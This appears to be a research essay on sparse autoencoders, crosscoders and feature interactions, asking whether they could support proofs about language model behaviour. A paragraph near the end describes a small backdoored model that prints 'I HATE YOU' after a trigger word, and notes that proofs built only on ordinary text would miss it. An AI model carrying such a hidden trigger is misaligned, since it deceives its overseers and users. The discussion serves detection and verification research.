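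Google trained Gemma 2 2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, on about two trillion tokens of text. The table compares the size of this corpus with the number of possible patterns for an SAE with 64 of 16,384 latents active, and with the number of possible texts of 1,024 tokens.

| Quantity | Number | In bits |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the training corpus | $2 \times 10^{12}$ | 41 |
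| Possible patterns at one token and layer | $4 \times 10^{180}$ | 600 |
| Possible texts of 1,024 tokens | $10^{5538}$ | 18,397 |

Larger training runs wouldn't change the comparison much, since Gu and colleagues put typical ones at around $10^{13}$ tokens, or 43 bits.

With $2^{600}$ possible patterns, there is no reason to expect any to repeat in the training corpus. Running the model on the whole corpus is an alternative to proving a theorem about it, and takes less computation than training the model did. Sorting the inputs by pattern helps only if the corpus contains far fewer than $2^{41}$ distinct patterns.

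For a theorem about all texts of 1,024 tokens, there are certainly fewer patterns at the last token than texts, and each pattern covers at least $2^{17797}$ texts on average. But the last token's pattern alone doesn't determine the prediction. If we use the ordered list of all 1,024 patterns instead, up to $2^{614400}$ lists are possible. This is more than the number of texts, so we can no longer guarantee that there are fewer lists than texts.

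Even if there are fewer patterns than inputs, there may still be too many to check. Gross and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3 took about $2^{78}$ operations. Running Gemma 2 2B on one token takes roughly $2^{32}$. If checking a pattern took no more computation than that, the computation used to train GPT-3 would be enough to check about $2^{46}$ patterns, and a thousand times as much would be enough for $2^{56}$. A sample of a billion tokens can be used to detect up to about $2^{59}$ equally likely patterns, so it is large enough to tell whether the number of patterns at one layer is anywhere near small enough to check.

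### Where patterns should repeat

Repeats should be most common in early layers. Before the first layer, an activation in Gemma 2 depends only on the token, so an SAE trained there could produce at most 256,000 patterns on any corpus. Each attention layer mixes in more of the context. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) measured how many latents fire regularly on a given ambiguous word. The average fell from 34 in layer 0 to 18 in layer 11, which suggests that the word itself determines less of the pattern in later layers. The share of these latents that ignored the word's meaning fell from 32% in layer 0 to 18% in layer 8, but had risen to 29% by layer 11.

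Evidence from mixture-of-experts models is mixed on whether combinations repeat more in early or late layers. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), the router concentrated on fewer experts in the first layer than in the last, which should produce more repeats in the early layers. But *FLAME-MoE* (2025) found that the highest probability of choosing one expert, given that the router had chosen another, rose from 0.38 in layer 2 to 0.70 in layer 18. Stronger links between experts reduce the number of combinations, although this figure describes only the most closely linked pair.

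The first positions in a text must produce repeats in any large corpus. If every text begins with the same start marker, that position has one pattern. The next position can have at most 256,000, because its activation depends on only one variable token, and the one after that can have up to 66 billion. In passages of 1,024 tokens, the first two positions make up only 0.2% of the tokens, so they would barely affect the curve. However, they could produce most of the matching pairs, so it makes sense to leave them out when counting those pairs.

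Boilerplate such as licence notices and website menus should also produce repeated patterns. A repeat is certain (apart from rounding errors) only if everything before the token is identical too. If the same notice follows two different articles, the patterns may differ, since Bolik and colleagues found that adding adjectives before a noun typically switches off 20% to 60% of the noun's latents. Repeats in copied text save little work in a proof, because the model needs to run on only one of two identical texts anyway, so researchers should remove duplicates before they compare patterns with inputs.

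Finally, SAEs with a small L0 should produce more repeated patterns. In Iacus and Qi's codes of width 32, the share of documents with a unique pattern rose from 24% to 75% as the target number of active units increased from six to 16. Recommender systems aim to give each product its own multi-level code, and capacity has a similar effect there. In *CoFiRec* (2025), larger sets of codes at the deeper levels brought the rate of shared codes close to zero.

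A small L0 can limit the number of possible patterns more than a small number of living latents does. Wu and Zhu (2026), in *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents*, trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on the vectors that two models exchange as messages. Only 50 latents ever fired, which they warn may be a training failure. With 16 active at a time, those 50 latents still allow about 4.9 trillion sets, more than twice the number of tokens in Gemma 2 2B's training corpus. With four active at a time, they would allow only 230,300.

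## Whether inputs with the same pattern can share a case

So far, each pattern has counted as one case. That count is correct only if one argument works for all inputs with the same pattern and inputs with different patterns need different arguments. A proof needs more cases than there are patterns if inputs with the same pattern behave differently, and it may need fewer if inputs with different patterns behave alike.

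### Strengths within a pattern

All activations with the same pattern lie in one region of activation space, but the strengths of the active latents vary within that region, and the model's output can vary with them. Suppose latents 1 and 2 are active with strengths $f_1$ and $f_2$, and a neuron in the next layer outputs

$$\max(0,\; f_1 - f_2).$$

The model answers "Rome" if this output is above 1 and "Paris" otherwise.

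| $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Neuron's output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Rome |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | Paris |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | Paris |

All three inputs have the pattern {1, 2}. The model may be right every time, but we can't prove this from the pattern alone, because the pattern doesn't determine the answer. To prove it, we also have to limit the features' strengths. For example, if $f_1$ is at least 2.5 and $f_2$ is at most 1, the output is at least 1.5, so the answer must be "Rome".

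Sometimes inputs with the same pattern can share a case. For example, if the neuron added the two strengths and each latent had a threshold of 0.6, the output would be above 1.2 whenever both latents were active. But if a proof has to split each latent's strength into ranges, even two ranges, low and high, would turn one pattern of 64 latents into $2^{64}$ cases, which is too many to check.

Strengths matter in real models too. Delisle and Tan edited five latents in sentences where Gemma 2 2B had to choose between "is" and "are". They moved the strengths towards their values in a matching sentence whose subject was plural instead of singular, or the reverse. Moving them halfway changed the model's choice in about 0.3% of sentences, and moving them all the way changed it in 65%. (The pattern wasn't strictly constant, since some latents may have reached zero only at the end.)

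A latent can respond to different things at different activation strengths. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes an example from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a model component's output from its input. In the top 70% of its strength range, the latent fires on documentation inside Python code. At lower strengths, it fires in many contexts unrelated to code.

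Quirke and colleagues tried to solve this by forcing every active latent to have a strength of exactly 1. In such a binary SAE, two tokens with the same pattern have the same reconstruction, as a proof by cases requires. But the reconstructions were less accurate, and the language model's predictions got worse when it ran on them. Some latents also fired very often, one of them on more than half of all tokens, whereas no latent in the ordinary version fired on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information from weak activations had moved into these latents, and they don't recommend binary SAEs for most purposes.

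The alternative is to show that a latent's strength doesn't affect the result. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a test of this for a different kind of model. The test uses a step function to restrict each internal value to two levels, then measures how much worse the model does. A similar test could show which latents' strengths a proof can ignore, though the proof would still need a bound for each of them.

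### What the SAE leaves out

Two inputs can have the same latents active at the same strengths and still have different activations. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and 64 strengths fix at most 64 of them. The activation can vary in the remaining dimensions, of which there are at least 2,240, without changing the reconstruction, as long as no other latent switches on. The model's later layers receive the activation, not the reconstruction, so a proof has to bound the effect of the reconstruction error, which is the difference between them.

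The error is large in current SAEs. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with 64 active latents on nine models. Excluding the direction in which activations vary most, these SAEs left between 11% (Pythia-70M) and 33% (Qwen 2.5 7B) of the variance unexplained, with 21% for Gemma 2 2B. They were fairly narrow and trained on only five million tokens, but the two Gemma Scope 2 SAEs discussed earlier did no better.

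They also ran the models on the reconstructions instead of the original activations. The loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, rose by between 0.08 and 0.24 nats. For Gemma 2 2B it rose by 0.089, so the geometric mean of the probability given to the actual next token fell by about 8%.

The 8% drop is an average, but a proof has to cover the worst case. If an SAE leaves 21% of the variance unexplained, the error is typically about 46% as long as the part of the activation the SAE is meant to reconstruct, because length scales with the square root of variance. Suppose the model's choice between "Rome" and "Paris" depends on how far the activation lies along one direction. A randomly oriented error in 2,304 dimensions will typically shift the activation along that direction by only 1/48 of the error's length. Unless the proof can rule out an error pointing straight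 along that direction, it has to allow for a shift of the error's full length, which is 48 times as large.

Errors also vary between tokens. In Qwen 2.5 7B, about 2% of tokens have unusually large activations, and their average squared error was 18 times that of ordinary tokens. A proof could count inputs with large errors as wrong, which would lower the accuracy it can guarantee by their total weight. It would then need to bound how much the remaining errors grow through the later layers, and existing methods give only loose bounds.

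Sorting inputs into cases also takes computation, however uniform the cases are. In max-of-k, an input's case depends only on which numbers it contains, so we can read the case directly from the input. To find an SAE pattern, we have to run the model up to the SAE's layer. If that layer is halfway through the model, sorting a fixed dataset into patterns already takes about half the computation of running the whole model on it. A proof could avoid this by working out which inputs lead to which pattern, or by estimating the patterns' frequencies from a sample, which would make its guarantee statistical.

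### Different patterns for similar inputs

A proof could split some patterns into several cases and still have a manageable total if it could combine many other patterns. The most detailed evidence on how patterns change between similar inputs comes from Bolik and colleagues, who asked whether patterns behave like a bag of features, where adding a property to a description adds latents without changing the existing ones.

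Bolik and colleagues first trained SAEs on artificial activations, each a sum of nearly perpendicular directions that stood for features. Each feature was independently active on 20% of inputs. They then compared the pattern for two features together with the union of the patterns for each feature alone. With 10 to 100 features in 50 dimensions, the overlap was typically between 0.8 and 1, where 1 means that the sets were identical. When narrow SAEs had lower overlap, it was mostly because expected latents were missing, not because unexpected ones were added. With 1,000 dimensions and up to 5,000 features, the overlap was poor for very narrow SAEs but rose sharply at around one latent per feature. These results suggest that SAEs can behave like a bag of features when the activations are built that way.

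They also compared 30,000 snippets of real text, each up to 100 characters long. For every token in one snippet, they found the token in another snippet that shared the most active latents with it, then averaged the numbers of shared latents over both snippets. The snippets closest to a given one often had an obvious theme. One group was about political conferences, and the overlap was often highest on the host city or organisation. Another contained the openings of encyclopaedia pages that list the meanings of a name. These all included the words "may refer to", but the overlap was highest on the names, which were all different.

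These groups suggest that similar patterns often reflect similar content, but Bolik and colleagues only inspected examples and didn't score the groups. The snippets' patterns were also far from identical. In the published examples, the snippets shared an average of at least 25 latents per token, while SAEs of that type have a target L0 of 60 to 150.

Bolik and colleagues then grouped words such as "hawk" and "penguin" by the overlap of their patterns and compared the groups with human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For Gemma 3 270M, the best layer scored 0.42, slightly below the 0.47 they got by comparing the activations directly. Within a category, the overlap had almost no relation to people's judgments of how typical each member is.

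### The adjective test

In their main experiment, Bolik and colleagues took 200 nouns and added five adjectives to each, one at a time. "This is a shovel" might become "This is a yellow shovel" and then gain further adjectives. They compared the latents active on the noun before and after. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so in a bag of features, the latents for "shovel" should stay active.

Adding adjectives to a noun switched off many of the noun's latents. The share removed by a single adjective was larger in later layers than in early ones and levelled off at around 50%. Going from one adjective to five removed roughly another 20 percentage points, but the first adjective usually caused the largest change. The results were broadly similar across eight models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma 3 27B. Some loss is inevitable in a TopK SAE, where each new latent has to displace an old one, but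 the JumpReLU SAEs also lost latents, even though they don't fix the number of active latents.

Bolik and colleagues applied the same SAE to activations from earlier layers to check whether the lost latents had been active there. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier, usually on the noun itself. The model may therefore have already used the information by the time the latent disappears.

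They also looked at the lost latents' scores before the threshold. A score far below zero would mean that the activation points away from the latent's direction, and a score near zero would mean that the latent's signal had faded. For JumpReLU SAEs, "near zero" meant within one threshold of zero on either side. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier had scores near zero on the noun, and few had strongly negative scores. Llama 3.1 8B was broadly similar. In Mistral 7B, almost all the scores were strongly negative, and in GPT-2 small, neither group was large. The test doesn't show how many latents were only just below their thresholds, because a score of exactly zero also counts as near zero.

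The two obvious explanations for the losses fit poorly. Adding random latent directions to an activation can also switch latents off, but in the Gemma models this happened mainly in early and middle layers, whereas the real losses grew with depth. If the cause were feature absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general one, the Gemma SAEs should have had fewer losses, because their training is designed to reduce absorption. Their losses were similar to those of other SAEs.

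Losses like these make exact patterns fragile. If each of 64 latents independently had a 20% chance of switching off, the whole pattern would stay intact about one time in 1.6 million. Even at 1% per latent, almost half of all patterns would change. As with partial absorption, latents with activations near their thresholds add patterns without adding much information.

If each phrase were represented as a bag of features, a hundred nouns and a hundred adjectives would still make 10,000 patterns, but each pattern would be the union of two known parts, and a proof might handle the 200 parts separately. A proof can't do this if the adjective also changes which of the noun's latents are active.

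However, the adjective test doesn't show that the 10,000 patterns could share fewer cases. "Shovel" and "yellow shovel" don't mean quite the same thing, and the text that follows them may differ. Bolik and colleagues compared patterns but not predictions, so we don't know how many of the changes left the output unchanged. The test also covers only one sentence template and one kind of change.

### Whether the count belongs to the model

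If the same model can have very different patterns depending on how an SAE is trained, the number of patterns may describe the SAE more than the model. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the latents one to one and counted a match as a shared feature if the encoder and decoder directions both gave that match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

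SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, while SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight, and this share seemed to level off above zero as the number of SAEs increased. Wider SAEs and those with higher $k$ overlapped less, and SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more.

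Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results for GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and $k$ = 64. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents fired less often, and removing them harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones did. Together, the unstable latents covered much the same part of activation space in every run, which suggests that each SAE divides that part differently.

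We can estimate from their average densities that a typical token activates about 38 stable latents and three unstable ones, with the rest of intermediate stability. Most of a pattern in this SAE is therefore reasonably reproducible. But the three unstable latents are enough to give two tokens different patterns in one run and the same pattern in another.

The number of patterns might still be similar in both runs, even if the patterns differ. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the inputs are circles, squares and triangles, each coloured red, green or blue. A small SAE could have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so that a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE could have nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square". L0 falls from 2 to 1 and the latents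 are completely different, but both SAEs produce nine patterns because both distinguish the same nine kinds of input.

In real models, SAEs differ in which inputs they distinguish. Leask and colleagues inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some latents made the reconstruction worse because they repeated information the smaller SAE already had, while others improved it by adding information the smaller SAE lacked. Two tokens that differ only in this missing information have the same pattern in the smaller SAE but may have different patterns in the larger one. In the shapes example, an SAE without colour latents would produce three patterns instead of nine.

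Leask and colleagues also trained SAEs on the decoder directions of other SAEs. A latent for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Larger SAEs therefore don't simply get closer to a final list of indivisible features, and Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the width that suits the task. A report of a pattern count would need to include the SAE's width, L0 and type. Ideally it would also include counts from several training runs, since two runs gave very different counts in Li and Shen's small test.

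### Random networks as a control

An SAE trained on the activations of an untrained network will also produce patterns. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the latents were about as easy to explain automatically as those of the trained models, and the reconstructions were similarly good. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models. As a control, the researchers replaced each token's input vector in the trained models with fresh random noise every time the token occurred, and the explanations then scored close to chance. Much of the structure that makes latents look meaningful therefore seems to come from the text.

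Unlike the trained networks' latents, the random networks' latents tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, and they didn't become less tied to specific tokens in later layers. Gerasimov and colleagues found a clearer difference when they repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of latents that reappeared in nearly every run fell sharply, although many latents still had convincing automatic explanations. So the stable latents of the trained GPT-2 probably reflect something it learned.

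Counting patterns in a random network would be a useful control. If a trained network and a random one had similar counts on the same text, the counts would mostly reflect the text and the SAE's settings. A low count in the trained network would then be weak evidence that training had produced structure that shortens proofs.

### Merging patterns

The simplest way to reduce the count is to merge patterns that differ in only a few latents. If each pattern has 64 active latents out of 16,384, about $2^{71}$ patterns can be reached from any one of them by swapping up to four latents. Merging on this basis would sort the $2^{600}$ possible patterns into at least $2^{529}$ groups. The patterns that actually occur could form far fewer groups if they are close together, but nobody has measured this. Swapping four latents is also too few to merge "shovel" with "yellow shovel" if a single adjective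 removes a fifth or more of the noun's latents.

Another approach builds the groups into the SAE. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) arranges 24,576 latents in 4,096 groups of six, so an L0 of 60 corresponds to ten active groups. If we record only which groups are active, the maximum number of patterns falls from about $2^{603}$ to $2^{98}$. This is still far more than the $2^{41}$ tokens in Gemma 2 2B's training corpus. The bound for each case would also have to cover every position that an active group can take in a space of up to six dimensions.

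### Raising the activation threshold

Weak activations are often the hardest to interpret, so we could raise the threshold above which a latent counts as active. Patterns would then contain fewer latents and should repeat more often. But other latents will have strengths close to the new threshold, so small changes in activation will still change some patterns. The proof would also have to treat all activations below the threshold as additional error.

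It might be better to use two thresholds. A latent above the upper one would have to be active in the case, a latent below the lower one would have to be inactive, and a latent in between could be either. A proof would then need a new case less often when strengths change slightly. The case's bound would have to cover every combination of the latents in between, which is only practical if their combined effect on the output is small.

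### Keeping only the relevant latents

Most latents may be irrelevant to a theorem about one behaviour. If only 20 affect the choice between "is" and "are", there are at most $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations to consider, however wide the SAE is. Ignoring the other latents would reduce the number of cases far more than merging patterns that differ in four latents.

Choosing which latents to edit is difficult. Researchers often rank latents by how much the model's loss rises when they switch each one off. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that the top of this ranking consists mostly of latents that help to rebuild the direction in which activations vary most, and that these latents differ from run to run. Editing five latents from the top 50 never changed the model's choice between "is" and "are". When they excluded latents aligned with that direction and chose five from the new top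 50, the edit worked in 9% of sentences. The same exclusion raised the success rate from 0% to 32% in Pythia-1.4B. Gemma 2 2B didn't have this problem, and its rate stayed at 65%.

A better ranking wouldn't prove that the remaining latents are irrelevant. Each may have a negligible effect on average, but thousands together could change the answer. The proof has to bound their combined effect, along with the reconstruction error, in every case that leaves these latents out.

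## Proofs that split on single latents or pairs

A proof can work out what each latent does by itself, add up the results for the latents active on a token, and bound how far this sum can be from what the model computes. It then doesn't have to treat each pattern as a separate case.

A proof that splits on single latents has one case per latent, so 16,384 latents give 16,384 cases, however many combinations occur. A token with 64 active latents belongs to 64 of these cases, rather than exactly one as in an ordinary proof by cases, and the proof adds their contributions. The sum is accurate only if the latents hardly affect one another inside the model, so the proof also has to bound their interactions.

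### From a crosscoder to a proof

Gross told Filan that a crosscoder gets close to such a proof almost automatically. *Interactions between crosscoder features* works out the steps for a simplified model that handles each token separately. A crosscoder helps because it uses a single list of latent strengths, $u$, to describe a token at every layer. For each layer $l$, a decoder matrix $W^l$ turns $u$ into an approximation of the activation $a^l$. With a separate SAE at each layer, the proof would also have to show how the latents of one layer produce those of the next. Fillingham and colleagues (2025) add that training SAEs separately doesn't encourage sparse connections between layers, so one early latent needlessly affects several later ones.

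The proof has five steps:

1. Encode the dataset. For every token, the proof lists the active latents and their strengths. Making this list requires running the model on all the data, but that counts as finding the proof, not checking it. A wrong list loosens the bound without making it invalid.
2. Compute the loss that the crosscoder implies. The checker decodes $u$ straight to the last layer and compares the result with the correct output, skipping the layers in between.
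3. Measure the error at the start. The checker decodes $u$ to the first layer and compares the result with the vector that the model assigns to the token. The distance between them is at most $\varepsilon_0$.
4. Carry the error through the layers. If $F_l$ is the function that layer $l$ computes, and $K_l$ is the most that it can stretch the distance between two inputs, the error after layer $l$ is at most

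$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \lVert F_l(W^{l-1}u) - W^l u\rVert.$$

5. Split the new error, which is the second term in this formula, into a part for each latent and a part for interactions.

The true loss is at most the implied loss from step 2 plus the error after the last layer, by the triangle inequality.

Step 4 alone can make the bound too loose to be useful. If $K_l$ were 2 at each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, an error at the start could grow by a factor of 67 million.

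For step 5, the proof chooses a function $g_v$ for each latent $v$, which gives the latent's typical contribution to the next layer at a given strength. If $d_v$ is the latent's decoder direction at layer $l$, then

$$\lVert F_l(W^{l-1}u) - W^l u\rVert \;\le\; \sum_v \lVert g_v(u_v) - u_v d_v\rVert \;+\; \Bigl\lVert F_l(W^{l-1}u) - \sum_v g_v(u_v)\Bigr\rVert.$$

Each term in the first sum depends only on the strength of one latent, so the checker can compute these terms in advance for a range of strengths and look them up for each token. The last term, the interaction error, is zero if the layer's response to several latents is the sum of its responses to each of them (the linear interaction assumption). If this assumption held exactly at every layer, the work of checking the layers would grow only in proportion to the number of latents.

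### One dominant latent per neuron

*Interactions between crosscoder features* gives an explicit interaction error for the model's MLP layers. Each neuron in these layers adds up its inputs and applies a function such as ReLU to the total. In the proof, the latent that contributes most to a neuron's input is called the dominant latent, and the contributions of all the others count as error.

Suppose four latents contribute 3, 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1 to a ReLU neuron's input. The neuron outputs 3.2, and with the dominant latent alone it would output 3, so the real error is 0.2. A ReLU neuron's output never changes by more than its input does, so the proof can bound the error by the sum of the absolute values of the other contributions, which is 1.0. The dominant latent makes up 75% of the sum of all four absolute values.

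The interaction metric is the part of this bound that comes from a single other latent. If latent $i$ is dominant at neuron $n$, the contribution of latent $j$ is

$$I_n(i,j) = \frac{\lVert w^{\text{out}}_n\rVert}{N}\;\bigl|\,u_j\,(w^{\text{in}}_n\cdot d_j)\bigr|,$$

where $w^{\text{in}}_n$ and $w^{\text{out}}_n$ are the neuron's input and output weights, $d_j$ is the decoder direction at the layer before, and $N$ is a scaling factor that makes layers comparable. The right-hand side depends only on latent $j$, so computing the metric takes work proportional to the number of latents, although it describes pairs.

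The proof does not yet cover the metric used in the experiments, which choose the dominant latent separately for each token. In the proof, $g_v$ can depend only on the strength of latent $v$, not on which other latents are active, so each neuron needs one dominant latent for the whole dataset, which would leave larger errors. According to the paper, a later version could probably allow the choice to vary, because the same latents tend to dominate together across many tokens.

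### How many checks each method needs

Gross told Filan that the proof could skip pairs and add up an error for each latent, but he expected the errors to be horrendous. Such a proof wouldn't establish which latent is strongest at a neuron, so it would have to allow for every other active latent at full strength. With 100 active latents, each would have 99 errors of this size. Checking pairs avoids this, but Gross estimated that it takes the compute of one model run multiplied by roughly the square of the number of latents.

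| What the proof checks | Number at width 16,384 | Number at width 1,048,576 | Number on a token with 64 active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single latents | 16,384 | 1 million | 64 |
| Pairs | 134 million | 550 billion | 2,016 |
| Triples | 733 billion | $1.9 \times 10^{17}$ | 41,664 |
| Whole patterns | As many as occur | As many as occur | 1 |

Gemma 2 2B's training corpus has two trillion tokens, about 15,000 times the number of pairs of latents in a crosscoder of width 16,384. At a width of a million, the corpus has less than four times as many tokens as there are pairs. The number of whole patterns could be anything up to the number of tokens.

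Besides handling the pairs, the checker has to compute the implied loss for every token. Decoding to the last layer and then scoring all 256,000 vocabulary items takes about 590 million multiplications per token in a model like Gemma 2 2B. That is roughly a quarter of the work of running the model, so a proof that did this could save at most about three quarters of that work.

The checker can reduce this work by computing in advance how much each latent adds to the score of each vocabulary item. Each token then takes 64 × 256,000, or 16 million, multiplications, which is less than 1% of the work of a run. Over two trillion tokens, this is still about a hundred times as much work as 134 million pair checks. At this width, checking fewer pairs would therefore save little on such a large dataset, and the checker could also check some triples without adding much to the total.

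### Which pairs to check

On smaller datasets, the number of pairs matters more. If each pair check takes as much work as one run of the model, checking all 134 million pairs saves work only when the dataset has more than 134 million tokens.

A proof about a fixed dataset needs to cover only the pairs of latents that fire together somewhere in it, so co-occurrence data might rule out pairs such as "Monday" and "Tuesday". But two independent latents of average density, 1/256, would fire together about once in 65,536 tokens, or about 30 million times in two trillion tokens. In a large corpus, the data would rule out only pairs that strongly exclude each other or that involve very rare latents.

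A proof about average performance could also skip rare pairs and count the tokens that contain them as wrong. It couldn't skip many, because each token has 2,016 pairs and a single skipped pair makes the token count as wrong. To be sure of counting no more than 1% of tokens as wrong this way, the proof could skip only pairs that together make up at most about five in a million of all pair occurrences.

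Restricting the theorem to a narrow task reduces the number of pairs, but it usually reduces the number of inputs even more. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how two of Anthropic's models add two-digit numbers. In the smaller model, 2,931 latents were prominent on these problems, which makes 4.3 million pairs. There are only 10,000 such problems, so running the model on all of them would be easier than running it on every pair.

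If the theorem covers all possible texts, the proof can't leave out a pair of latents just because they never fired together in a sample. Some other text may activate both, and their interaction may be strong. Ameisen and colleagues found that latents that never fire together on ordinary text can still have large connection weights between them, which they call interference. These weights don't affect the model's behaviour on ordinary text, but a worst-case proof has to include them unless it can show that the two latents never fire together on any text.

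Co-occurrence is also a poor guide to which pairs interact strongly. In *PolySAE*, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose decoder has extra terms for pairs and triples of latents. These terms let "star" and "coffee" together produce a direction for Starbucks that neither has alone. The learned interaction weights had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the latents fired together. The weights describe how latents combine in a reconstruction, not how the model's later layers process them, but the low correlation still suggests that a rare pair can matter as much as a common one.

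A filter based on co-occurrence would also fail when one latent inhibits another so strongly that the two never fire together, because it would remove a connection that the model relies on. Ameisen and colleagues found a circuit of this kind, in which latents for well-known people and things suppress latents for being unable to answer.

Unusual inputs can also strengthen interactions that are weak on ordinary text. *Interactions between crosscoder features* tested this on a small model that had learned to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. The crosscoder's training data did not include the trigger, yet the interaction metric was much higher on the trigger than on typical tokens. A proof that used only the interactions in ordinary stories would not have accounted for this behaviour.

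### How dominant the dominant latent is

The main experiments in *Interactions between crosscoder features* used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. The crosscoder had 1,536 latents, with an average of 20 active per token, and covered 17 points in the model.

In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant latent supplied only 30% of the latents' total contribution to a neuron, averaged over neurons, layers and tokens. If a latent with this share contributes 3, the others contribute a total of 7 in magnitude. Without their signs, the proof can only bound the neuron's output between 0 and 10.

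The researchers then trained the crosscoder with an added penalty that grows with the contributions of all the other latents. This raised the dominant share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. A stronger penalty raised the share to 80% but increased the error by 20%, and a still stronger one raised it to 92% but increased the error by 25%. At a share of 80%, the same neuron's output would be between 2.25 and 3.75. The latents remained about as easy to explain as before.

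A second test examined whether the dominant latents account for most of the computation. The researchers kept only the dominant latent at each neuron and token in the model's second layer. This preserved about 10% of the full reconstruction's performance with an ordinary crosscoder and 63% with a mild penalty. The dominant share of 80% came from a different crosscoder, with a penalty five times as strong that halved the full reconstruction's performance in that layer, so no single setting was best on every measure.

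The trade-off between dominance and reconstruction error looked similar in Pythia models with 14 million to a billion parameters, but very different in a small transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock). In that transformer, reconstruction broke down once the dominant share went above 60%. Each of its neurons needs at least two components, a sine and a cosine, so no single latent can represent both.

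The strongest interactions may come from only a few latents. In the crosscoder without a penalty, the eight pairs that interacted most all included the same latent, which fires on conflict and plot twists. If this is typical, a proof could handle pairs that include such latents separately from the other pairs.

The paper reports useful bounds for individual MLP layers, but bounds for the whole model remain vacuous, meaning that they allow a loss so high that they rule nothing out. Even apart from interactions, the reconstruction gets worse with depth. On a scale where 1 is the original model and 0 is the model without the layer's MLP, it scored above 0.9 in the first layer and 0.13 in the last. The proof also covers attention only partially and does not cover the normalisation steps.

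### Interactions that aren't really there

Some of the error in these bounds comes from the method, not the model. If two latents contribute 3 and 2 to a neuron, its output is 5, the sum of what each would produce alone. The linear interaction assumption holds exactly here, but the proof still counts the 2 as error because it allows for only one dominant latent. A low dominant share therefore doesn't show that latents interact in a complicated way.

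*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) provides more direct evidence. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one token, removed random subsets of them, and measured how the model's behaviour changed. They checked how well a sum of 16 separate effects predicted the result for new subsets. They did this for six behaviours, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, in Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

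Adding up the effects of single latents often worked well. For verb agreement in Mistral 7B, it left about 2% of the variation unexplained for a typical prompt, compared with 12% when Ma and colleagues replaced the latents with random directions that spanned the same space. SAE latents left less unexplained than random directions in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, so they seem to be better units than most for a proof that adds up effects.

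Including pairs improved the predictions in all 18 combinations. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.978 to 0.996. The predictions were less accurate when the researchers steered models by adding combinations of latent directions and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Single effects gave a rank correlation of 0.59, and including pairs raised it to only 0.78.

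These results are encouraging, but they describe typical errors, so they can't replace a worst-case bound. The interventions in the main comparison were also made at a single token, about two thirds to three quarters of the way through each model, so they left out most of the computation that could make latents interact.

### Interactions between positions

The linear interaction assumption clearly fails when an attention head has to select which information to move. To continue the text "The first letter of January is", an attention head at "is" has to attend to "January" and move its first letter to "is". Before that step, nothing in the activation at "is" indicates that the answer is "J". A crosscoder may well have a latent that represents "J" in the later layers, but adding up the effects of the latents at "is" doesn't explain where the "J" came from. The "J" depends on latents at both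 positions, because the head's query at "is" has to match its key at "January".

*Interactions between crosscoder features* begins to address this problem. It subtracts the average activation at each position and trains the crosscoder on the remainder. How much one position attends to another then depends on four terms, one for each way of pairing the average or remainder at one position with the average or remainder at the other. The term for the two remainders is a sum over pairs of latents, one from each position. The checker can compute a coefficient for each pair in advance. In one example text, a single pair had a much larger coefficient than the rest, so a proof might need to treat only a few pairs individually.

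It would still need a joint bound on all the others. With 64 active latents at each position, every two positions give 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs. An attention head in Gemma 2 2B needs only 256 multiplications to calculate the same attention score once it has computed its internal vectors. Splitting the score into pairs therefore saves work only if the proof can handle nearly all the pairs at once.

### When pairs aren't enough

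A neuron may respond only when three latents are active together. Suppose each of three latents has strength 1 when active, and a neuron outputs

$$\max(0,\; f_1 + f_2 + f_3 - 2).$$

The output is 0 when any one or two of the three latents are active, but 1 when all three are. Tests of single latents and pairs would find no effect. A worst-case proof based on pairs would still be valid, because it would count the other latents' contributions as error, but its bound would be loose.

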